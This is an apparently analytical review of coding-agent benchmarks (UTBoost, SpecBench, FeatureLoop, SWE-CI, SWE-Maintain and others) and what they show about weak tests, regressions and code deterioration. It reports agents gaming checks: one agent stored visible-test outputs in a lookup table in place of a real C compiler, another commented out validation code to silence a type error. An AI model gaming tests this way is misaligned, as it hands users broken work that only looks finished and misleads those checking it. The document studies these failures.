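SWE-bench grades coding agents with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, and these tests can also be too weak. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked two subsets of the benchmark, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that professional developers had screened for quality). They used the language model GPT-4o to write additional tests, ran these on each agent's patch and on the developers' fix, and examined by hand any case where the two behaved differently.

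This design avoids the problem that made generated tests ineffective in the repair studies, because running the developers' fix shows what the repaired program should do. A user who has just asked an agent for a new feature has no reference version to compare against.

In one task, seaborn, a Python plotting library, had to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, the *x* and *y* values were missing from the same rows. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and passed. When a new test left out only an *x* value, the columns ended up with different lengths and the patch raised an error. In Yu and Martinez's terms, this was an incomplete fix.

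The additional tests showed that 36 tasks had inadequate tests. On those tasks, 170 of the 599 Lite patches that had passed were wrong (28%), as were 92 of 584 on Verified (16%). Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found faults in the program that reads the test logs, which sometimes recorded a stray message as the name of a test. Correcting both problems raised the number of wrongly accepted patches to 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified.

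*UTBoost*'s corrections changed the rank of 40.9% of the Lite leaderboard entries and 24.4% of the Verified entries as of December 2024. These percentages measure changes in rank, not how often agents' patches were wrong. Many agents had nearly equal scores, so a small correction could reorder them. The leader on Verified, for example, fell from 55% to 53.6% and into a tie for first place. *UTBoost* can miss faults, because it finds only what its new tests expose and examines only tasks that some agent had apparently solved. Still, its corrections revealed nothing like the error rate of 2015, when around nine in ten passing patches were wrong.

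SWE-bench tasks are fairly small changes to existing programs, whereas *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 whole systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the same features, as the specification says real users will. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The score of interest is the gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

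Agents passed nearly all the visible tests regardless of model, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores was smaller for more capable models and tended to be larger for larger systems. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although size was only a rough predictor (*R*² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points among systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. The main models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, have since been superseded, so the trends are more informative than the absolute figures.

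In the most striking failure, the agent built a lookup table instead of a working C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines and wrote code that returned the stored result whenever an input matched. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that ran the agent repeatedly and picked the best result chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

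Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimizes the test score at the expense of what the user wants. That seems too strong. Combined features are harder to build than separate ones, so even an agent trying its best would show a gap. Their follow-up experiment offers some support for this. When they added combined features to the visible tests, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once tests checked it. But the C compiler gap grew by 25 points and the gap on several other tasks barely changed, so missing tests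 were not the main obstacle for those systems.

### How far the analogy holds

GenProg had no description of what the program was for. It rated deleting the overlap check as highly as correcting it, since both repairs passed the tests. A coding agent can read the request, the comments and the name of the exception, and infer that the check is there to prevent double bookings. It can also write the missing test. These abilities probably explain much of the improvement since 2015.

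Agents can also make changes that the old tools could not. GenProg found no patch when the tests were strengthened, but an agent that fails a stronger test can often write better code, as the *SpecBench* database shows. Adding tests is therefore more promising for agents than the repair studies alone would suggest.

Agents and repair tools both tend to stop once the checks they can see have passed. For a repair tool this is a fixed rule. An agent could keep looking for damage after the tests pass, but visible tests still strongly influence what it does, as in the lkml case. The agent that silenced a type error by commenting out validation code made much the same repair that Kali would have made.

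The repair studies also evaluate one patch at a time, usually on code that people wrote, so they don't show what happens when an agent builds on its own overfitting patch. The newer benchmarks don't show how often agents break something that worked. *UTBoost* counts a patch as wrong whether it left the issue half fixed or broke another feature. In *SpecBench*, the agents build from almost nothing, so many of the failing combinations probably never worked.

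## How often working behavior stops working

To find out whether an agent breaks its own earlier work, researchers have to keep its code between requests and retest the earlier requirements after each one. Several groups did this in 2026. Their main figures range from one in nine requirements lost to regressions in more than three quarters of projects. The agents differ, but much of the variation comes from differences in what each group counted.

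### One broken rule, four rates

Suppose the room-booking project had run to ten requests. The agent carried out all ten, but it broke the overlap rule at request 3 and never repaired it. The user never changed the rule. That is a single regression, and there are at least four sensible ways to turn it into a rate:

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| New requests carried out | 10 of 10 succeed |
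| Working requirements that later faced another request | 1 of 9 lost (11%) |
| Stages at which everything requested so far works | 8 of 10 fail (80%) |
| Projects with at least one regression | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The second row omits the tenth requirement because no later request could have broken it. In the third row, the agent introduced the failure at only one of the eight failing stages and inherited it at the other seven.

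If the researchers had ended the run at its first failure, they would have recorded two passes and one failure, with seven rounds left unrun. Counting those seven as failures also gives a failure rate of 80%, but nobody would know how the agent would have done in them.

### Requirements that worked and were then lost

The second row is the most direct measure of regression. FeatureLoop, a benchmark that Feng and colleagues released in October 2026, provides such a figure. It has 61 tasks from 34 repositories, each with two to eight stages, and the agent keeps its code and conversation throughout. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later for connectors that reroute when someone drags a shape. In the main version, a simulated user also reports faults, at most twice per stage. No request replaces an earlier one,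 so the user still wants any requirement that the agent breaks.

The 12 models all date from July to September 2026. They are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, xAI's Grok 4.6, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Flash, three DeepSeek V4 models, two GLM 5.3 models from Zhipu AI and two of Tencent's own Hy models. They all ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, though none is a Claude model.

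Across these models, 642 requirements passed at some point and had a test result from a later stage. Of these, 73 (11.4%) failed a later check. A requirement that failed is included in the 73 even if the agent later restored it.

This rate covers all the remaining stages of a task, not a single request, and the average task has only three or four stages. A longer project would give each requirement more chances to break. The rate excludes the repository's original behavior, which a separate baseline suite checks.

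At most 148 of the benchmark's 209 requirements have a later stage, so the 12 models could have produced up to 1,776 observations. The 642 observations leave out nearly two thirds of those, because the requirement never passed or no usable later result existed. The count therefore misses some regressions. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke none of its 57 qualifying requirements, but the fuller log of its runs contains two regressions.

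That log records 104 regressions, 35 of which came from Grok 4.6. In one task, on the chat program NextChat, Grok repaired the first stage after a fault report, then introduced a runtime error while revising the second. The error persisted through the remaining four stages as Grok added profile, launch, status and theme features. The run produced 15 regressions and ended with a score of one out of six. One error that disables many features can therefore raise the regression count quickly. The 11.4% figure is less sensitive to this, and would be 10% without Grok.

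### Equal scores, different habits

Four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks, but they did not get there in the same way. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 are included for comparison:

| Model | Tasks completed | Working requirements lost | Regressions in the full log | Failed stages repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43 | 1 of 62 (2%) | 6 | 7 of 58 (12%) |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 3 of 59 (5%) | 5 | 9 of 56 (16%) |
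| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 8 of 55 (15%) | 9 | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 | 10 of 62 (16%) | 9 | 14 of 57 (25%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 0 of 57 (0%) | 2 | 7 of 58 (12%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 39 | 13 of 46 (28%) | 35 | 18 of 73 (25%) |

The two DeepSeek Flash models differ most sharply, which supports the view that preserving working behavior is a separate skill. But the size of the difference depends on the measure. V4 is ten times worse than V4.1 on lost requirements, while in the full log it has nine regressions to V4.1's six.

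Each model also attempted each task only once per version of the experiment, and chance affects the results a good deal. In 119 cases, a model failed a task in the version without fault reports and completed it in the version with them. In 57 of those cases, the successful run never received a fault report, so a report can't have caused the success.

An agent may also have few regressions because it had little working behavior to break. Tencent's Hy3 had four regressions, fewer than any model except GPT-6 Astra, but it completed only 22 tasks. It lost 6 of its 33 qualifying requirements, a worse rate than most models.

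### Why broken stages stay broken

When a stage failed after the agent's first response and the user reported the problem, agents got everything working within two corrections in only 113 of 733 cases (15.4%). This low rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents hardly respond to being told about a fault, because the 733 cases exclude stages that worked after the first response.

A stage passes only if every requirement so far works, so one fault that the agent cannot fix makes every later stage fail too, and each of those stages counts toward the 733 failed stages. Nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the failed stages but only 14 of the repairs. In the other tasks, agents repaired 99 of 379 failed stages, or 26%. Each report that an agent received mentioned at most two problems, so the agent could fix everything in the report and still fail.

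Feng and colleagues then read the records of all 263 failed runs. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent had not properly checked the path a user would take through the software. Some agents skipped the check. Others tested a stand-in, such as an internal data-merging routine that passed the agent's own test while the live service still used the old code. The CSV export in the booking program failed for the same reason.

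This plausibly explains why faults survive, but the researchers looked only at failed runs. If agents check just as poorly in successful runs, poor checking would not explain why some runs fail and others succeed. The 75.3% is also a share of failed runs, so it does not show how often agents skip proper checks overall.

### Longer projects

FeatureLoop tracks each requirement through only a few later requests, while *SWE-CI*, from March 2026, covers much longer stretches of development. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories and span an average of 233 days and 71 recorded changes. The agent starts from the old version of the code and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the later version's tests. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code. The same model normally fills both roles.

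Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so for more than half. The tests come from the later version, so an agent is not penalized for dropping behavior that the developers had removed by then.

This is the fourth row of the booking table, and it makes agents look much worse than the second row does. One broken test counts against the whole task, even if the agent fixes it in the next round. An agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would complete 20 rounds without a break only 23% of the time. So, at least in the longest runs, an agent can have a clean record on fewer than a quarter of tasks even if it breaks nothing in more than nine rounds out of ten. The project's owner may still care more about the 77% chance of at least one break.

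The agents' instructions also prohibited them from running any tests, which a separate system ran between rounds. The result therefore shows how often an agent breaks something when it can only read the code. Users normally let a coding agent run the test suite before it finishes, which should catch some of these breaks.

Regressions became more frequent as the rounds went on for 12 of the 20 models, and for 11 they affected a shrinking share of the tests. *SWE-CI* attributes this to agents finishing the easy requirements first and then resorting to trial and error on the hard ones. That may be right, but majorities this small are weak evidence of any trend.

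These models are older than the ones in FeatureLoop, and within each provider the newer models always scored higher overall. Current models may well do better, but FeatureLoop can't confirm this because it counts requirements over much shorter tasks.

### When a series fails for other reasons

Other experiments compare how well agents work on their own code and on known-good code. Agents usually do worse on their own code, but the difference is not necessarily due to regressions.

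EvoCode-Bench (Shen et al., May 2026) tests agents on 227 rounds across 26 tasks in two ways. In the persistent run, the agent starts at round 1 and builds on its own code until it fails a round's cumulative tests, which ends the run. It gets four attempts at each task and earns credit for a round if any attempt passes it. In the run from a reference state, the agent starts with correct solutions to all earlier rounds already applied and tries the target round once.

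The 13 agents included Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and models from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues have since tested newer models from OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, and Cuadron and Gupta have tested the newer Claude Fable 5.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best persistent score, 54.0%, but passed 76.7% of rounds from the reference state. Opus 4.6 had the best score from the reference state, 78.9%, but came third in the persistent runs with 44.0%. Averaged over all agents, the pass rate from the reference state stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8. The persistent pass rate fell from 46.7% at round 1 to 21.3% at round 5 and 15.8% at round 8.

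Shen and colleagues attribute much of this fall to the state of the agent's accumulated code. But the fall alone does not show that agents harmed their own code, because ending each run at its first failure would also produce a fall. Suppose an agent's code was always as good as the reference and it had an independent 55% chance of passing each round. It would get through five rounds in 5% of attempts, and in at least one of four attempts 19% of the time, which is close to the observed 21.3%. The close match is partly luck, since real rounds are not independent and the 13 agents vary widely.

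A similar problem affects the most quoted comparison, that 57.0% of the rounds that failed in persistent runs (12,111 of 21,234) were solvable from the reference state. A run that ends at its first failure can contain only one round that the agent tried and failed, and the evaluation logged only 3,657 run records. Agents therefore can't have attempted at least 17,577 (83%) of the rounds counted as failed in those runs. The total is also too large, since 13 agents attempting each of 227 rounds four times would produce only 11,804 results. Some rounds were probably counted several times because interrupted runs left more than one record.

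If a round never took place, solving it from the reference state shows only that the agent can do that kind of work. The 57.0% figure is therefore close to the ordinary pass rate from the reference state, and it does not show that agents' own code caused 57% of their failures. Even at round 1, where both kinds of run start from the same files, agents could solve 15.0% of the failures on the other try.

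*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty because its agents continue after a failure. Its dataset, SWE-STEPS, consists of chains of 3 to 11 pull requests (proposed code changes) from six Python projects. In one setting, the agent starts each pull request from the developers' code, while in another it keeps its own code and conversation throughout the chain.

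On a subset of 80 pull requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 53 when starting from the developers' code but only 35 when starting from its own. The counts were 43 and 35 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 45 and 39 for GPT-5.2. All three models are now several versions old.

Regressions do not explain the general drop in completed pull requests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its own code, the share of regression tests it passed fell from 92% to 82%. But that share rose from 74% to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 82% to 88% for Gemini 3 Flash, even though both completed fewer pull requests. It barely changed for GPT-5.2.

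Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify the 45 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest group, with 20 cases, was "solving previous issues", in which the agent worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one case, the agent had to fix how the data library pandas handles nested JSON data. It saw test output left over from a pull request two steps earlier, mistook it for its task and rebuilt the earlier feature. The agent failed the new request but did not necessarily break anything that had worked before.

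An additional experiment with a different agent, Aider, suggests that the long conversation caused a large part of the problem. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aider passed 38% of the tests for new behavior when it started from the developers' code, and 21% when it kept its own code and the conversation. When it kept its own code but started a new conversation for each request, it again passed 38%. These averages may be unreliable, because the figures for individual repositories are identical to those for another setting, which looks like a copying error. Aider also has no good way of condensing a long conversation, so long conversations may affect other agents less.

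Agents also do worse on larger changes, even when these come in a single request. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the release notes for a new version of a Python project and asks for all the changes at once. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 22.9% of the 48 releases in SWE-EVO. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 25% of the releases.

A release counts as solved only if every test passes, and the average release has 874 tests, most of them regression tests. Le and colleagues also give partial credit, but any broken regression test reduces it to zero. An agent that completes nearly the whole release but breaks one old function gets the same score as an agent that does nothing. The low scores show that large changes are hard, but not how often the agents broke something.

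Giving agents the requirements in stages may even help. In FeatureLoop, agents completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, and 51.6% when they received the same requirements one stage at a time, with no fault reports. The staged approach also used about 75% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which may explain some of the gain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a series of requests is harmful in itself.

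### The reported rates side by side

| Study | What it counts | Reported result | Regressions only? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Requirements that passed and had a later check | 11.4% lost | Yes | Run continues; user reports faults |
| *SWE-CI* | Tasks of up to 20 rounds | Regression in over 75% of tasks for most models | Yes | Run continues; architect sees failing tests |
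| Shen and colleagues | Rounds in which all current requirements work | Best agent passes 54.0% | No | Run ends |
| Shastry and colleagues | Pull requests completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from 66% to 44% | No | Run continues |
| Le and colleagues | Whole releases completed | Best model solves 25% | No | Only one request |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the last three mix regressions with features that never worked, and the first two measure regressions in different units. Converting between those units would require knowing how many requirements each project had, how many later requests each requirement faced, and whether breaks tended to occur together.

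The first two results, 11% and 75%, are compatible, and the agents in the two studies could have been similarly reliable. If agents lose one requirement in nine over tasks of three or four stages, few projects will get through 20 rounds without losing any.

### People and real projects

FeatureLoop, EvoCode-Bench, SWE-CI and SWE-STEPS have no human participants, so it is hard to say whether the 11% of working requirements lost in FeatureLoop is a lot. Their reference versions pass the tests, but the researchers selected tasks for which this was true, so the reference versions can't show how often people make the same mistakes. Under the ordinary-regression account, developers with equally poor tests would break as much. Testing this would require developers to work through the same requests.

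In real projects, the rate at which teams revert agent-written pull requests is a poor measure of silent breaks. Teams revert changes for many reasons, including a change of plan, and they often fix a regression with a new edit instead. They also can't revert a change for damage they haven't noticed. A low revert rate could mean that agents rarely break anything or that nobody has found the breaks yet.

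Records of what users say to their agents may be more useful. Feng and colleagues cite a collection of real coding sessions in which users repeatedly corrected the agent and reported failures. This supports the way they designed FeatureLoop, but a complaint that something is broken doesn't show that it once worked. To show that, someone would have to run the same check on the earlier version of the code.

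### How much of the failure is regression

EvoCode-Bench and FeatureLoop both sort failures by cause and include regressions as a category. In EvoCode-Bench, a language model assigned one main cause to each round an agent attempted and failed, and the researchers reviewed every label. Among weak, middling and strong agents alike, 87–90% of failures were missed requirements, meaning the code did not do something the current round called for. Regressions, outdated behavior, lost context and setup problems made up the rest.

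The same study also reports that regressions made up 18.2% of failures among the strongest agents. This figure can't have the same denominator as the earlier percentage, because the two would add up to more than 100%. It covers only the later rounds of the top three agents. Such subsets can be tiny. At round 2, regressions reached 35% of the top agents' failures, but that was only about six of 17.

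The share of failures caused mainly by regressions varies more clearly with the type of request. It was 2.4% when the user asked for something new, 11.2% when the user corrected existing behavior, and 6.4% when the user reversed an earlier decision. After reversals, another 14.9% of failures came from code that still followed the old decision. Correcting a feature means editing code that already works, so the agent has more working code to break.

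These shares are probably too low. Each failure is counted under only one main cause, so a round in which the agent both missed the new requirement and broke an old one may count only as a miss. Weak agents also tend to fail in the first few rounds, before they have built much that a later edit could break.

In FeatureLoop, Feng and colleagues attribute 13 of the 263 final failures (4.9%) mainly to regressions. Another 69 runs ended with software that would not build or run properly, and 65 of those met none of the requirements. Many of these are also regressions in the ordinary sense, because the repository worked before the agent started. Counting all 69 raises the share to 31%. In most of the remaining failures, a feature behaved incorrectly, relied on inconsistent data, or was never connected to the part of the program people use.

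Regressions therefore account for between a twentieth and a third of the final failures in FeatureLoop, and probably for a minority in EvoCode-Bench. Cuadron and Gupta found that breaking existing behavior was the most common cause of failure for nearly every model, but their setup makes regressions more prominent. They removed or rewrote unclear requests, which should reduce missed requirements, and they left inherited failures out of the total.

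The share of failures that are regressions also depends on how good an agent is at new work. If an agent rarely misses a new requirement, regressions can make up most of its failures even though it seldom breaks anything. The proportion of previously satisfied requirements that an agent breaks is more useful for deciding how much to trust it with working code. Among the FeatureLoop models, that proportion ranged from 0 of 57 to 13 of 46.

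## Deteriorating code or inherited failures

Tests can reveal inherited failures, but not what Pan and colleagues call code debt. In the booking program, a test for overlaps would fail if the check were missing but pass if the code contained three working copies of it. To measure code debt, researchers have to compare how well agents build on agent-written code with how well they build on human-written code that behaves the same way.

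### Code that grows longer and more tangled

SlopCodeBench provides the most direct evidence that agents' code deteriorates as they extend it. Its latest version has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it starts a new conversation with its existing code and a new specification. The specifications describe commands and outputs but not internal structure, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints. It sees a few examples but none of the tests.

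Orlanski and colleagues measure deterioration in two ways. One is verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a loop that only copies a list, and a separate check finds duplicated blocks.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each condition or loop adds one. Every function gets a mass:

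mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the fraction of the code's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the booking function has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, for a mass of 120, and ten small helper functions have a mass of 4 each. Erosion is then 120/160, or 75%. If the agent split the booking function into parts with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion would fall to zero, even though the program would do the same thing.

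Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, a command-line tool called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function first used Python's standard command-line parser, but by the last checkpoint the agent had replaced the parser with a hand-written loop in which seven options each had their own near-identical pair of branches. Across the benchmark, duplication nearly doubled over the course of a problem, while the density of flagged patterns hardly changed.

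Human code in 473 open-source Python projects was tidier than agents' code, with average erosion of 0.34 compared with 0.68, and average verbosity of 0.19 compared with 0.44. Agents' erosion also grew about five times as fast per step, but this difference is less convincing than the difference in averages because the steps are not equivalent. A checkpoint adds a set of features to a new program, whereas a human "step" is the interval between two randomly sampled commits, often in a large and mature project.

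### Does the mess make agents fail?

No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all old and new tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Newer models may do better, but in October 2026 Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, listed none.

GPT 5.5 passed all the new tests at 55 checkpoints, but its program also passed every test from earlier checkpoints at only 29 of them. At the other 26, at least one earlier test failed. The published figures don't show whether the agent had just broken the feature being tested or had never got it to work.

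Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed their core tests, which check the behavior spelled out in the specification, fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. Tangled code could explain this decline by making later work harder. But the later specifications may be more difficult in themselves, and nobody tried them on a well-designed version of the same program. Most later checkpoints also started from code that already failed some test, so inherited failures could explain the decline equally well.

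Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted success at the next. Its correlation with the next pass rate was −0.018, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Program length had a stronger correlation with the pass rate, at −0.212. Erosion was also weakly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), and length more strongly (0.502). These correlations pool very different problems, which could hide an effect within individual problems, but they give little support to the idea that tangled functions make agents fail.

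A test of prompts comes closer to an experiment. One prompt told the agent to avoid a list of bad habits, including oversized functions, deep nesting and variables used only once:

| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Checkpoints solved, ordinary prompt | Checkpoints solved, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
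| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The prompt made the code much cleaner, but no model solved more checkpoints. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, reduced erosion less and lowered the solve rate for all three models. With both prompts, the code started cleaner but still deteriorated in most cases. The two prompts raised costs by an average of 12.1%.

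If tangled code caused most of the later failures, cleaner code should have helped. The result is inconclusive, because the instructions may have diverted the agents' effort from correctness and canceled out any benefit from cleaner code. The table also reports one run per combination, and GPT 5.5's drop is 11 checkpoints.

### Agent code that passes the same tests

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou et al., 2026) compares agent code with human code, which SlopCodeBench does not do. Its method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. It first deletes the bodies of the relevant functions and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The rewritten code must pass every test that the original passed, but fail the tests for the benchmark's own issue, so that the issue still needs solving. The same model then tries to solve that issue twice,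 once on the agent's rewrite and once on the original human code.

The experiment covered Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the model resolved fewer issues on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Some of the other differences come from very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, for example, reflects two tasks out of 16. Over the 406 tasks shared by all four models, the average loss was about 5.5 points, ranging from zero for GPT-5 to 9.6 points for GLM 4.7.

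This looks like the result the deterioration account predicts, because the agents' code passed all the existing tests but was still a worse base to build on. Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which the model succeeded on only one of the two versions. When the agent's rewrite changed how the code validated inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). The rewrite's complexity and length did not predict which version would fail.

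For example, suppose the booking program's original function raises an error when someone books a room that doesn't exist, but the agent's rewrite treats it as a room with no bookings. If no existing test covers an unknown room, both versions pass. A user then asks for a feature that suggests similar names when someone mistypes a room. If an agent builds it to show suggestions when the error is raised, the feature will work with the original code but not with the rewrite, which never raises that error.

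The rewrite in this example is closer to an inherited failure than to code debt, because it isn't hard to change but behaves differently from the original in a way that no test caught. CodeThread can guarantee that a rewrite passes all the tests, but not that it behaves the same as the original.

However, such differences explain only part of the loss. A language model reviewed 262 cases in which only the human version had succeeded and traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) to behavior that the rewrite had changed. The causes of most of the others remain unknown, so some may be code debt.

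The selection of cases may also favor human code. The original code always has the bug or missing feature that the issue describes. When an agent's rewrite happened to fix that problem, Patel and colleagues excluded the case because there was no second step left to test. The exclusion was necessary for the design, but it removed some cases in which the agent's code was the better base.

### The same task from two histories

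CodeThread covers only agent code that passes the existing tests, but in practice agents also build on code that fails them. Pan and colleagues compare the two situations in their October 2026 benchmark, SWE-Maintain. Earlier benchmarks could not separate their effects. *ChainSWE* (2026), for instance, finds that agents fix far fewer bugs when they work through a series of them in code they have already modified, but its comparison mixes the effects of untidy code and inherited bugs.

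SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three changes that the project's developers made, in their original order, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the preceding changes and once from its own. Both runs use the same request, model, limits and hidden tests, and every task begins in a fresh conversation, so any systematic difference between the runs must come from the code the agent starts with.

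Pan and colleagues first confirmed that, at every step, the developers' changes passed all the tests accumulated so far. They removed old tests when a later change deliberately replaced the behavior those tests checked. They also used the first change to estimate how much the two runs differ by chance, since both start from the same code there. The success rates differed by only 1.8 points, and the run that would later build on the agent's own work scored higher.

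Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | New task solved and all earlier tests pass: from developers' code | The same, from agent's own code | Difference | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
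| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

Agents did 5.6 points worse on their own code when judged on the new task alone, and every combination of system and model showed a loss. The loss grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Much of that increase follows from how success is defined, because an agent that starts with an earlier test already failing can succeed only by fixing a fault it wasn't asked to fix, which agents almost never do.

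The 7.6-point loss on the new task is more informative because it shows that inherited failures also hinder new work. Mismatched names could explain part of this loss, if the next task relies on a function that the developers added and the agent named differently. But agents still lost 4.4 points when the inherited code only produced wrong results. Starting points with inherited failures account for more than nine tenths of the 5.6-point loss.

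The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed tasks that an agent's earlier change had already solved by accident, and a few they could not check. In the remaining 619 pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that agent code is as good a base as the developers' code if it keeps earlier tests passing.

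That conclusion is reasonable for the observable cases, but these were the easier ones. When starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks where their own code had inherited failures. Agents seldom produce clean code on the harder projects, so the experiment can't show how well they would build on it there. The interval for the new task alone runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a small amount of code debt is still possible.

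### What the agents inherited

Agents started 1,349 of the 1,996 later tasks (68%) from code they had written that failed an earlier test. Many of the failed requirements had never been met, so the 68% is not a regression rate.

In 28% of these cases, the agent made no valid change in the preceding task, so the feature didn't exist. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, the tests failed because of missing names or functions that took different arguments than expected. Pan and colleagues could not classify the rest.

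Failures build up quickly even without regressions. In the runs where agents built on their own work, they passed the tests for the first change only 43% of the time on average, so more than half of the second tasks started from code that had failed the first task's tests. Most of these failures resemble the booking program's CSV export, which never worked, rather than its overlap rule, which worked at first.

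By the third task, an inherited failure could be a defect carried forward or a regression that a later edit introduced, and the published breakdown doesn't separate the two. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, labels them separately.

### How often agents break clean code

The SWE-Maintain runs that start with the developers' code can still provide a direct estimate of regressions. All earlier tests pass at the start of those runs, so if a test fails afterward, the agent must have broken it in that single change.

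From this clean start, Claude Code with GPT-5.6-Luna solved 110 of the 200 later tasks (55%), but it solved only 82 (41%) with all earlier tests still passing. In the other 28, about a quarter of the tasks it solved, it broke something that an earlier request had established.

Across all ten combinations, as with Claude Code, about 26% of solutions broke something. On average, 45.6% of tasks were solved, and 33.6% were solved without breaking anything. For the four systems that let the model explore the project freely, the rate of breakage ranged from 21% to 31%. It was higher for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps and solved far fewer tasks.

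The changes were small. The developers' own versions changed a median of 17 lines, and agents had at most two earlier requests to preserve. The estimate also excludes any damage agents did in attempts that failed the new task.

SWE-Maintain's rate of a quarter is high next to FeatureLoop, where 11% of working requirements failed at some later stage, but the first figure is a share of successful changes and the second a share of requirements. The different conditions probably matter too. FeatureLoop's agents kept their conversation, so they could look back at the user's earlier requests. In SWE-Maintain, the agent had no record of the earlier requests and could not run the hidden tests for them, so it had to infer from the code which behavior mattered.

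The estimate therefore applies to an agent that starts fresh on a project whose recent features have no tests it can run. If the project kept a test for every request, the agent could catch many of these breaks before finishing.

The agents often broke working behavior even though they had correct code and a short conversation, so neither inherited mistakes nor forgotten instructions can explain the failures. Preserving old behavior may be a separate skill, or these may be ordinary regressions in poorly tested code. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because no human developers attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

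### Why the studies disagree about clean code

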